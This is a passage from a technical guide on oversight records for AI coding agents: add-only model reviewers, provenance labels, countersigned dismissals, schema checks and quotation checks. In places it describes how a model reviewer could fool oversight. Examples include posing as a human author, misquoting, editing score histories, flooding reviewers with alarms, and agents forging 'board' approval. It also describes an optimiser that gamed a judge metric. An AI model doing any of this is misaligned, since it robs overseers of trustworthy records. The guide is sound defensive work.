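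The number of false alarms an add-only reviewer raises per added catch is sensitive to the assumptions. The model would add about 100 false alarms at Sonnet 5's false-alarm rate and about 2,000 at the rate in the later Sonnet 4.6 run. With false alarms held at 297, if the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions, as they did on the unfamiliar set, the model would add about 5 catches, or one for about every 60 false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, it would add about 12 catches, or one for about every 24 false alarms.

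### Breast screening with an additional AI reader

Breast-cancer screening also involves finding rare cases, and clinics have tried an add-only reader on real patients. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening provider where two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman for more tests but an AI system flagged her images, another radiologist reviewed them, so the AI could lead to a recall but not cancel one.

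De Vries, Lip and colleagues later tested a newer version of the same system in Scotland (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026).

| | Hungary, live use | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 15,953 | 10,889 |
| Cancers found by routine reading | 238 | 106 |
| Extra reviews after an AI flag | 1,186 | 1,345 |
| Extra recalls | 48 | 55 |
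| Extra cancers found | 11 | 11 |

Counting the pilots before live use, the Hungarian clinics found 24 extra cancers from 70 extra recalls.

Finding each extra cancer took more than 100 extra reviews but only four or five recalls, because the radiologists rejected about 96% of the AI's flags. In Scotland, 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less, and the total number of readings rose by 6%. Recalls rose by 11.3%, and for 44 of the 55 additional women recalled, the extra tests found no cancer. An organisation that has a person check alarms before it blocks anything gets a similar benefit, because most false alarms lead to a short review instead of a blocked action.

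Ng and colleagues calculate that a higher threshold would have cut the extra reviews in the Hungarian scheme's live use from 1,186 to 457 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Neither study has yet followed the women long enough to count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated a limited power to dismiss, in which the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need a recall. This would have cut the reading workload by 37% without missing any cancer that routine screening found. Combining this with the extra reader would have cut the workload by up to 31% and kept all 11 extra cancers. This is good evidence against treating every dismissal as too dangerous, although a radiologist still read every mammogram and the result comes from a simulation.

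### Letting a model dismiss software warnings

Results are worse where the model dismisses warnings by itself. Software companies use static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it and warns of possible bugs, but many of the warnings are false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Tencent's developers take 10 to 20 minutes to check each warning.

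The best method, which combined a model with static analysis, dismissed 94% to 98% of the false warnings, depending on the model. That would save roughly 50 to 110 hours of checking. It also dismissed 12% to 25% of the 105 real bugs. It dismissed the largest share of both with GPT-4o and the smallest share of both with Claude Opus 4.

These were older models, but a newer one did no better on harder code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that let GPT-5.5 decide which of 200 warnings about Android device drivers to dismiss. Of these warnings, 40 pointed to confirmed bugs. The systems dismissed 123 to 127 of the 160 false warnings, but also 11 to 18 of the 40 that pointed to bugs. Telling one of the systems to put avoiding missed bugs first reduced the number it missed from 18 to 11.

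Li and colleagues then had a fixed program decide whether to dismiss a warning. The model writes a small test program that sets up the relevant piece of code. Automatic checks look for signs that this setup excludes inputs or paths that could trigger the bug. A static analyser then works through every possible execution of the test program, and the system dismisses the warning only if none of them produces the error. With GPT-5.5, the system dismissed 102 false warnings and no real ones.

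When GPT-5.5 had the analyser's results and made the final decision, it dismissed 98 false warnings and 4 real bugs. Choosing by overall accuracy would have led to the wrong design, because the analyser-based system scored 71%, while the three systems in which a model made the final decision scored 73% to 76.5%.

None of the 40 bugs were lost, but that result is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The researchers had also debugged their automatic checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The method works only for questions that a program can settle.

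The losses can vary widely by type of vulnerability. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities in a standard benchmark (22%). The rate was only 1.1% for SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field. It was much higher for weaknesses that are harder to trace through code, where the agent sometimes assumed protections that did not exist. A company that tested the agent only on SQL injection could have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use for everything.

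### When the rule is worth its price

An add-only reviewer is worth using when the harm it prevents outweighs the work of checking its false alarms. In the 10,000-action example, the harm from a missed action would have to outweigh the work of about 245 checks. That work would take about 41 hours at Tencent's 10 minutes per check, or about two hours at 30 seconds, as for many of the reviews in Scotland. Losing the tests that guard a company's refunds could easily outweigh 41 hours of work, but deleting a temporary file would not. *AgentTrust* similarly recommends the combination for production data and irreversible operations, and rules alone for interactive developer tools.

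Most companies can reduce false alarms before giving up on the add-only rule. They can raise the reviewer's threshold, as the screening studies did in simulation, or tell it what they routinely permit. They can also use it on fewer actions. In a small pilot, *AgentTrust* consulted the model only when the rules had already returned warn or review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms, but a reviewer used this way never checks actions that no rule flagged.

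The arithmetic also depends on people checking the 397th alarm as carefully as the first. If they have time for only 150, the extra alarms may keep them from checking real ones that the rules had found, and a dishonest reviewer could overload the staff deliberately. A company should work out how many alarms its staff can check before it sets the threshold.

If the rules' own false alarms are the main burden, the company can fix the rules, or have the model explain each alarm and a person sign off on any dismissal. Du and colleagues report that such explanations cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3, which saves much of the labour while a person still decides. Letting the model dismiss alarms by itself is reasonable only for kinds of alarm where the company has measured how many real problems this misses and can accept that number.

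## Recording who wrote each entry and correcting entries without deleting them

A person who signs off on a dismissal needs to know which entries came from a model and what input that model had. The file-watching program, the engineer and the reviewer can all be wrong, and none of them may erase an earlier entry, so the record also needs a way to add corrections.

### What to store with an annotation

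In the refund case, the engineer wrote at 14:40 that there seemed to be no replacement for the deleted tests. At 14:41, the reviewer wrote "The deletion was requested in the task". If the review took two minutes, it began before the engineer's entry, but a later reader could easily assume that the reviewer had considered the objection and rejected it. The software that calls the reviewer can prevent this by storing a hash of everything it sent.

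| Field | What a reader can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Kind of author | Whether the entry may lower the verdict |
| Model version that answered | Whether a fault found in one version affects this annotation |
| Hash of the prompt | Whether the reviewer worked from the approved instructions |
| Hash of the material shown | Whether the reviewer had seen the engineer's entry |
| Schema version | What the fields meant when the reviewer filled them in |
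| Entries relied on | Which annotations to recheck if an earlier entry proves wrong |
| Entry superseded | Which earlier entry this one replaces in the current view |

The model that answers may differ from the one the company requested, as happened in Yang's tests. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for the data that software reports about its own operation, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered. In its example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4". The provider field is less dependable. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* warns that it may not match the actual provider, because many services offer other companies' models through OpenAI's interface.

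A company can also keep the provider's identifier for each answer, which would let it ask the provider about a particular annotation. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, stores these identifiers even when the user has turned off logging of the full requests, according to the institute's *Log Files*.

The two hashes are useful only if the company also keeps the text they were computed from. The prompt hash matters most when someone else can edit the reviewer's instructions, as with GitHub Copilot.

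Recording a schema version with each entry helps prevent people from reading an old entry by a newer definition. Suppose that in version 1 of the company's format, "requested: yes" means the task asked for some kind of clean-up, and in version 2 it means the task named this file. Someone who reads a version 1 entry by the version 2 definition will wrongly believe the reviewer claimed that the task named the file. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, requires a version on every record so that software can choose the right rules for reading it.

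The software has a record of what it sent to the reviewer, but only the reviewer can list the entries it relied on, and that list is a claim that could be wrong. The list is good enough for finding annotations to recheck. When deciding how far to trust an annotation, the company should assume that anything the reviewer saw could have influenced it.

### Why the author label comes from the channel

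The storage program should set each entry's author from the credentials used to submit it, and ignore any information about the author in the entry itself. If the program took the author's name from the text, a model reviewer could begin its annotation with "Payments team:" and the program would file it as a human entry. An honest reviewer could also get its own version wrong.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that works in a similar way. Each event arrives with a label for its source, and a policy written in advance sets the label for each source. The US rule on electronic records in drug regulation, which predates AI agents, requires companies to check, where appropriate, that data came from a valid source, such as a particular terminal (eCFR, paragraph (h)).

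For this to work, the reviewer needs its own account. If it runs under an engineer's account, the storage program will label everything the reviewer writes as human-written. The channel shows only who submitted the text. An engineer can paste in a paragraph from a chatbot, and the company will know only if the engineer mentions it.

### Programs and people that pass on a model's opinion

Suppose a script searches the reviewer's annotations for the word "requested" and writes "Deletion authorised: yes" whenever it finds it. The script is a fixed program with its own credentials, so the channel label would classify its output as a rule entry. But the output only restates the reviewer's opinion. It is derived evidence, meaning evidence produced from other entries, and the company should treat it as coming from the model.

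Kenneth Biba worked out the general rule for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He was concerned about sabotage through bad data, such as a corrupted table of transport routes that a military logistics program later reads. He assigned every program and piece of data an integrity level. Under the report's "low-water mark" policy, a program that reads data of a lower level drops to that level and can then modify only data at that level or below.

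For an oversight record, two levels are enough. Let L be 1 for anything that involved no model output and 0 for everything else. If a writer w produces an entry e from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

L(e) = min(L(w), L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

The script has level 1 and the annotation it reads has level 0, so the script's output has level 0. Adding more scripts does not raise that level. MITRE proves that information at the end of any chain of reading and writing has a level no higher than the information at the start, because each step takes the minimum of the levels involved.

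| Entry | Submitted by | Made from | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent deleted test_refunds.py" | Fixed program | File system | Rule entry |
| "Deletion authorised: yes" | Fixed program | Annotation | Model evidence |
| Summary of the engineer's note | Reviewer | Human entry | Model evidence |
| Note that a model drafted and an engineer accepted | Engineer | Model's draft | Both labels |

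Recent defences for AI agents use the same rule. *SPA* (2026) treats a model's summary of an untrusted email as untrusted too, so an attacker cannot get the agent to act on the email by having the model summarise it first. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the rule to an agent's stored memory and lets only the owner raise a trust level. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the trust label to the stored item, because an earlier system erased its labels at the end of every run. An oversight record also needs labels that last, since someone may read an annotation a year after the review.

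The rule would have been useful in METR's investigation, where an AI summariser treated approval from "the board" as genuine. The approval came from the misbehaving agents' own message board, and a label showing this would have made the problem much easier to spot.

MITRE's report also treats running a program as a form of reading it. By that logic, if a model wrote the file-watching program, everything the program reports has level 0. This seems harsh, but models now write a great deal of code, and a subtle error in the file-watcher would affect every case. The practical answer is for a person to check the program once and sign that version, after which its reports count as rule entries.

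The low-water mark policy does not work for people, because an engineer who read a single annotation would drop to level 0 and could never again write an entry that counts as human. Biba noticed the same problem with programs, called the behaviour "rather disagreeable", and found no remedy except restarting the program.

A milder variant in the report suits people better. It blocks nothing and only records a "corruption level", the lowest level of any information that could have influenced the data. Biba thought a similar scheme, which lowers the level of the data instead of the program, was a poor fit for computer systems because it reveals improper changes without preventing them. That is a much smaller drawback for an oversight record, which people keep so they can see such changes.

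A human note that a model drafted needs both the "human" and "model" labels, for example "drafted by the reviewer, accepted by the engineer without changes". A single label would hide either that a model drafted the note or that a person took responsibility for it. Birkholz and colleagues' draft standard has a "mixed" label for code that a person and a model wrote together, but it does not show which of them drafted the code and which approved it.

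Labels this coarse can be too restrictive. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models paraphrase and combine their inputs, so labels can get lost, and that treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. A finer method would follow each piece of information through the model, which *Kairos* describes as an open problem. Coarse labels restrict a reviewer less than a working agent, though, because people can still read a level 0 entry and it can still raise an alarm, even though it cannot lower a verdict.

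### Correcting the refund case

Under the minimum rule alone, nothing that began as a model's opinion could ever count for more, even after a person had checked it. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) provides a way for it to count for more after such a check. Clark and Wilson took their ideas from bookkeeping. Before computers, bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes by adding new entries, so any sign of erasure suggested fraud.

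In their model, people can change important data only through approved procedures. A procedure that receives untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it. Each procedure also writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did. For an oversight record, the approved procedure is a countersignature, in which a person checks the reviewer's proposal and signs a decision.

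Suppose the reviewer looks further into the refund case and finds that another file, test_billing.py, also tests refunds.

| Entry | Time | Author | Content | Verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | File-watching program | Agent deleted test_refunds.py | Review |
| 2 | 14:40 | Engineer | "I can't find a replacement for them." | Review |
| 3 | 14:41 | Reviewer | "The deletion was requested in the task." | Review |
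| 4 | 15:10 | Reviewer | Proposes dismissing the flag on entry 1, because test_billing.py covers refunds | Review |
| 5 | 15:30 | Payments team lead | Dismisses the flag on entry 1: "I ran test_billing.py and it covers the refund cases." | Clear |

A fixed program then computes the current view, which is what people see first:

1. Replace any entry that someone with permission has corrected, and link to the original.
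2. Set aside any flag that a person with permission has dismissed.
3. Return the strictest outcome among the remaining flags, or clear if none remain.

The view now reads: "Agent deleted test_refunds.py. The payments lead dismissed the flag at 15:30, on a model's proposal, because test_billing.py covers refunds." The view still reports the deletion because the dismissal changed only the company's response to it. All five entries remain readable.

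In step 2, people can dismiss alarms from the reviewer as well as from the fixed rules. Otherwise, one false alarm from the reviewer would hold a change forever. The verdict is still monotone because a new annotation can add a flag but not remove one.

The team lead's entry has to name the flag it dismisses. If it contained only "Agreed", the program would have to use the reviewer's proposal to determine what the lead had agreed to. The reviewer might have proposed two dismissals in the same annotation, one for the refund tests and one for a deleted access check, and the lead might have noticed only the first.

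A dismissal also covers only what the person looked at. If the agent deletes test_billing.py at 16:00, the file-watching program raises a new flag and the verdict returns to review. If the lead's 15:30 dismissal lists test_billing.py as something it relied on, a program can also mark that dismissal for another look, since the reason for it no longer holds.

### Who may sign

The reviewer cannot countersign its own proposal, and the agent under review cannot sign at all. Clark and Wilson's principle of separation of duty would also restrict which people can sign. Under that principle, the person who orders goods should not also approve the payment, so that fraud requires two people to cooperate. In the refund case, the person who gave the agent its task has an interest in seeing it finished, so someone else on the payments team should sign.

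*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same principle to software by requiring at least two independent parties to raise the authority of a stored item. The parties must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. Two AI reviewers with separate accounts would literally satisfy this rule, but that is too weak for a dismissal, because Yang found that models tend to miss the same harmful actions. At least one party should be a person. For something as damaging as deleting customer data, the company could require two people and not count the AI reviewer.

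The drug-records rule is a useful guide here too. It requires checks to ensure that only authorised people can sign or alter a record, and written policies that hold individuals responsible for what they sign. A shared "payments-team" account would make both requirements hard to meet.

In a small company, the engineer who set the task may be the only person who understands the refund code. Letting that engineer sign, with a label showing that the same person set the task and signed, is probably better than having a colleague approve something they cannot judge.

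### When the rule itself was wrong

If the agent had only moved test_refunds.py to another folder, dismissing the flag would clear the case but leave a false statement in the current view. The team lead should instead correct the statement with a superseding entry, such as "Agent moved test_refunds.py to the archive folder". The view then shows the new sentence, and the original report is one click away.

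This fits the drug-records rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e), which allows changes that do not obscure earlier information. The rule also requires the computer to generate the audit trail, so that the trail does not depend on people reporting their own changes. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The rule does not apply to a software company's coding agent, but the company could adopt the same standard, with an exception for personal data that the law requires it to erase.

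The reviewer may be the first to detect that the file was moved. It can propose a correction, but the original entry stays in the view until a person signs it. Otherwise the reviewer could lower the verdict by changing the facts behind it.

A bug in the program is more serious than one wrong report. Suppose the file-watching program has reported all 400 files moved in the past six months as deletions. Signing 400 corrections by hand would be tedious, and people would soon stop reading them. Instead, the company can fix the program, give it a new version number and rerun it on the stored file events, so that each new rule entry supersedes an old one.

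But one approval could then lower 400 verdicts. Whoever approves the fix should read the code, see the list of verdicts that would change, and check a sample of them. Clark and Wilson do not let the person who approves a procedure also use it, which here would stop an engineer from approving the fix while their own changes are waiting for release. If a model wrote the fix, this check also allows the new entries to count as rule entries.

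The company should store the old verdicts too, each with the time it was made and the version of the program that produced it. An auditor who saw only the recomputed verdict might think a manager had delayed a cleared change for no reason, when the verdict at the time was "review."

### How Inspect stores a changed score

People often need to change results in Inspect, for instance when a model graded some answers wrongly. Inspect's edit_score function replaces a score but keeps the original and every later value in a history, with an author and an optional reason for each edit. The function also adds an event to the log of that test case. Changes to a log's tags and notes go into a separate append-only list, and the original values remain available.

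This is close to the superseding entries described above, and much better than overwriting a number in a spreadsheet. But Inspect is not mainly for keeping oversight records, and this method falls short for that purpose in four ways.

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for these functions, says the author is whatever text the caller supplies. Its example uses "anthony", and a model with access to the function could supply the same name. It also warns people who receive logs from others: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it."

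By default, Inspect also recalculates the overall results as soon as someone edits a score. If a company released any model that scored above 0.9, a reviewer could change the decision by raising a score from 0.4 to 0.95, even though the history would still contain the 0.4. A company using Inspect this way would need a separate program that reads the whole history and ignores any increase that no person has signed.

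Marking a test case as invalid requires information about who did it and when, but the function that reverses this doesn't accept either. If an edit supplies new notes for a score, they replace the old notes in the current view, including a model grader's explanation of its grade, unless the person editing copies the old notes across. The old notes remain in the history.

The edit history is stored in the same file that people edit. Edits change a copy in memory, which write_eval_log saves over the original unless the caller chooses another location. Anyone who can save the file can thus shorten its history, and detecting this requires evidence from outside the file. For logs in Amazon's S3 storage, Inspect can refuse to save if the file has changed since the user opened it. This prevents users from accidentally overwriting a colleague's edit, but it does not stop someone from opening the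 latest version and removing part of its history. The company could reduce the risk by storing each saved version as a new file that nobody can overwrite. Inspect already creates a new file when someone reruns a failed test.

### Who made an OpenTelemetry evaluation

OpenTelemetry defines an event for recording the result of an evaluation, such as whether an answer was relevant. The event can contain:

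- the name of the measure, such as "Relevance"
- a score
- a label, such as "pass"
- an explanation
- an error type
- the identifier of the response that someone or something evaluated

None of these fields identifies the evaluator. The descriptions of the score and explanation mention "the evaluator", but an event with the label "pass" and a fluent explanation could come from a person, a fixed program with a template, or any model.

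A reader might identify the wrong model. OpenTelemetry recommends attaching the evaluation to the operation it evaluates, and that operation's data can include a model name. In the refund case, this would be the coding agent's model. Someone looking for the author of "The deletion was requested in the task" could find that name and conclude that the agent, rather than a separate reviewer, wrote it.

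These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository. The field list on its main site has four fields for evaluations (name, score, label and explanation), but again none for the evaluator. Until the standard adds one, a company can add its own fields for the kind of evaluator, the model version and the identifier of the evaluator's own response. The company's verdict function can use these fields, but software from other vendors will probably ignore them and show only the score, label and explanation.

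## Checking a model's output before it enters the record

Provenance labels show readers which entries came from a model. The storage program can also check an annotation's form and citations before filing it. These checks catch invented citations and keep a model's output from passing as a rule result or a human decision, but they cannot establish that the annotation is true.

### Schema validation and constrained generation

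A schema defines which fields and values an entry may contain, in a form that a program can check. Companies often write schemas for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. In schema validation, a fixed program compares the model's finished output with the schema and accepts or rejects the output.

Constrained generation applies the schema earlier, while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step the software removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest. An allowed token with probability p gets the new probability p/Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

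Suppose the reviewer is choosing a finding type, and each type is a single token. It gives "alarm" a probability of 0.4, "comment" 0.3 and "authorised" 0.3, but the schema does not allow "authorised". Constrained generation divides the two permitted probabilities by their total, Z = 0.7, which raises "alarm" to about 0.57 and "comment" to about 0.43. With validation alone, the reviewer would sometimes write "authorised", and the company could see this and look into why. With constrained generation, the company would see only a permitted type, with no sign that the reviewer might otherwise have written "authorised".

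Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises that responses under a schema are "Always valid", and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes a similar promise. A company should still validate what it receives. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, includes a test of both companies' built-in modes. GPT-5.6 complied with the schema on 98.8% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 98.3%. At those rates, 10,000 reviews would include 120 to 170 invalid outputs, though a short annotation schema would probably fail less often.

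### A schema for annotations

The company in the refund case could use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "case": {"type": "string"},
    "entry": {"type": "integer"},
    "quotation": {"type": "string"},
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "finding": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["alarm", "rule_error", "propose_dismissal",
               "comment", "no_finding"]
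    }
  },
  "required": ["case", "entry", "quotation", "reasoning", "finding"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reviewer has to name the case, point to an entry, quote from it, give its reasoning and choose one of five types of finding. Only an "alarm" finding can make the verdict stricter. A reviewer that finds nothing still adds an entry marked "no_finding".

No field can hold a verdict, an approval or a signature. The schema also omits the author, time and model version, because the storage program records them. The last line rejects any field that the schema does not list, which JSON Schema would otherwise permit. Some providers have required that line. When OpenAI launched its Structured Outputs feature in 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it supported only part of JSON Schema, required the line on every object and allowed no optional fields.

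This output is valid:

```json
{
  "case": "refund-tests",
  "entry": 2,
  "quotation": "I can't find a replacement for them.",
  "reasoning": "The engineer knows of no other refund tests.",
  "finding": "alarm"
}
```

This one is invalid:

```json
{
  "case": "refund-tests",
  "entry": 1,
  "reasoning": "The deletion was requested in the task.",
  "finding": "authorised",
  "verdict": "clear"
}
```

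The second output has no quotation, uses a type of finding that is not on the list, and adds a field for the verdict. Any one of these is enough to reject it. Even if the verdict function never reads the extra field, a programmer could later write a dashboard that displays every field called "verdict", and the reviewer's opinion would appear there as the company's decision.

A reviewer can still write "The payments lead approved this" in the reasoning field. People and other models may believe it, but no program will count it as an approval.

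### Checks that need the rest of the record

The validator receives only the annotation and the schema, so it cannot check whether entry 2 exists. The storage program has to check that and two other things.

| Check | Where the program looks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cited entry exists | The entries that the reviewer saw | Cites entry 7 when the case has three entries |
| The quotation occurs in it | The text of the cited entry | Quotes entry 2 as "I found a replacement" |
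| The reviewer was assigned the case | The assignment list for the account that submitted the annotation | A reviewer of marketing emails annotates the refund case |

The program should also reject very short quotations. An empty quotation satisfies the schema above, and it would pass a simple text search too, because an empty string occurs in every text.

Models rarely cite sources that do not exist, but some quote their sources inaccurately. *VetScore* (2026) examines six models' answers to veterinary questions. Each model had to supply excerpts from its sources. For each model, at most 2% of citations pointed to a nonexistent source. The share of excerpts that matched the source exactly ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, but Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts.

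Requiring an exact match would therefore reject many honest quotations from weaker models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept two looser kinds of match in *Verifiable by Construction*. One is a normalised match, where the program first standardises details such as capital letters, spacing and the style of quotation marks. This is safe enough for an oversight record. Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted exactly in 45% of its citations, and another 24% matched after normalisation.

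The other kind allows an ellipsis, as long as the fragments appear in the source in the same order and at least two of them have ten characters or more. That is too loose for an oversight record, because a reviewer could quote "The payments team has not approved the deletion" as "The payments team has … approved the deletion" and pass the check. The company can instead refuse ellipses and have the reviewer submit a separate annotation for each passage.

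Matching by overall similarity has the same weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks research papers' claims of novelty, accepts a quotation if its matching score exceeds 0.6. Leaving "not" out of the sentence about the payments team changes only one word in eight, so a check with that threshold could easily accept the misquotation.

### The citation checker in "Confidently Wrong"

A program can also supply the quotation itself. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system that decides whether people meet legal requirements, such as those for British citizenship. A model reads the law and drafts rules, and a fixed program applies them to each person. Every passage the model reads carries a tag, such as BNA1981#Schedule1/P1.1 for a paragraph of the British Nationality Act 1981. The model has to cite these tags for each rule it drafts. A checker then looks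 up each tag and attaches the document's identifier, the section and a direct quotation.

With this design the model cannot misquote, but if it gives the wrong tag, the result is an accurate quotation of the wrong passage. The annotation schema includes both a pointer and a quotation, so that a mistake in either one will usually cause a mismatch between them.

If the model leaves out a citation or cites a tag that does not exist, the checker falls back on a weaker method. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find the passage whose meaning seems closest to the rule. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this step is probabilistic and may occasionally attribute a rule to a closely related but incorrect clause.

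Falling back on a similarity search when a citation fails could make the citation appear valid in an oversight record. Suppose the reviewer claims that someone requested the deletion and cites entry 7, which does not exist. The search might attach the claim to entry 1 because both mention a deletion, and a reader would then see a claim linked to a real entry. The company could still show the closest passage to a person as a suggestion, but it should record the citation as failed.

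A drafted rule can cite the correct clause and still not match it. Simpson and colleagues test for this separately by running the drafted rules on cases where experts have already decided the correct outcome.

### A valid entry can be false

The record in the refund case does not yet contain the agent's instruction, so the reviewer has nothing to quote in support of "The deletion was requested in the task." If the company starts storing each instruction as entry 0, the reviewer can cite that entry, quote "clean up what we no longer need" and repeat its claim. The output fits the schema, the entry exists, the quotation is exact and the reviewer is assigned to the case. But the claim is still false, because nobody asked for the refund tests to be removed.

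Zhang and colleagues measured how often a genuine quotation fails to support the claim it is attached to. They had 14 models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and support every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one example, it advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting week. A model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims.

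When another model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%, so most of these claims were not invented. The lower figure still matters for an oversight record, because a busy reader will probably look only at the quotation. Keeping claims short helps. Among claims with a genuine quotation, Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of those under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Telling the models that a quotation must support every point of the claim also helped most of them, to varying degrees.

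Other studies find the same gap between valid form and correct content. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that take orders, GPT-OSS 120B and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B both produced valid output every time under a schema, but GPT-OSS was right 81.3% of the time and Gemma 2%. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best result for correct values was 83.0% when models extracted data from text and 23.7% from audio.

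### When a program cannot read the output

The company has to decide in advance what happens to outputs that fail the checks. Wahi describes an early prototype in which a convenient default turned out badly. A model judge rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions, and the system kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings.

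One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned ordinary prose without any of the expected rating fields. The program that read its answers hit an error each time and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the broken instructions as the best version so far.

The error fell because the working judge was too generous. Suppose four programs deserve ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. Its average error is (2 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.25. Giving every program a 3, without reading any of them, has an average error of (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. PROCTOR's later rule of keeping a change only if the measured result holds up gives no protection when the measurement includes made-up ratings.

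A harsh default can also do damage. In another of Wahi's cases, rewritten instructions led a model to return a list where the scoring program expected a single object. The answers were correct and the JSON was valid, but the scoring program crashed. Depending on the setup, either the whole run stopped, or the new instructions scored 0% and the system discarded a change that worked.

Both programs treated a failure to read an answer as information about the answer. An oversight record should keep these separate, so **the company stores invalid output as invalid and counts the case as unreviewed.** The storage program keeps the raw text, marks it invalid and records the reason, such as "no quotation". The verdict function takes no finding from it. The case stays at review or stricter until a fixed program records that a valid review has finished, or a person takes over.

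Leaving an output that fails the check out of the record altogether would not be enough. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, retries an unreadable judgment up to three times, then flags it as a failure and excludes it from the average. Exclusion is sound for an average, but in an oversight record a case with no annotation could look like one in which the reviewer had nothing to report.

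Changing the finding is worse. If *OpenNovelty* finds that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty but cannot verify the supporting quotation, it automatically reverses the finding. Under the same policy, one misquoted word in the refund case would change an alarm to no alarm.

Retries are reasonable, but the company should keep every attempt. If the first attempt contains a real alarm with a faulty quotation, the second might pass the checks by dropping the alarm, and a person who sees only the second wouldn't know there had been one.

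A retry may also fail for the same reason as the original attempt. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response can stop partway because the model refuses to continue, and further attempts in the same conversation will keep failing unless the developer removes or changes the turn that led to the refusal. A log of a cyberattack could cause such a refusal, so a company that treats unreviewed cases as clear may miss some of the most serious ones.

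### Putting the reasoning before the finding

In the annotation schema, the reasoning comes before the finding. Wahi has some evidence for this order, from six attempts to bring the judge of software quality closer to the reference ratings. Over four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide, exact agreement drifted down from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the last round, Wahi kept the guide the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi argues that a model that writes the score first will then produce reasons to justify it.

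Agreement rose from 23 to 28 of the 54 sets of code, only three more than the 25 at which the judge had started. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, and Wahi ran each version only once.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) partly supports putting the reasoning before the verdict. Judges that had to give a verdict without any explanation generally did worse on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Those models may do much of their reasoning before they write anything visible, in which case the order of the fields would matter less. Putting the reasoning first is still a sensible default because it requires nothing extra.

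### Keeping the original entries in view

A company could go further and make the reviewer commit to its evidence before reaching a conclusion. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes this for model judges. The judge first collects notes with cited passages, the system locks the notes, and the judge then scores from the notes alone. This is meant to stop the judge from inventing reasons for a preference it already has.

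Singh (2026) tested a similar design in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* and found that it made judges worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each compared 1,500 pairs of answers, in both orders and under four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgments. In the structured procedure, the judge listed its evidence and gave a verdict in a single call that included the answers. In the locked procedure, the judge wrote down its evidence in one call, then gave a verdict in a second call that included only that record.

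| | Sonnet 4.5, structured | Sonnet 4.5, locked | GPT-5, structured | GPT-5, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with human preference | 76.0% | 71.7% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Changed its verdict when the answers swapped places | 9.4% | 18.9% | 7.9% | 15.9% |

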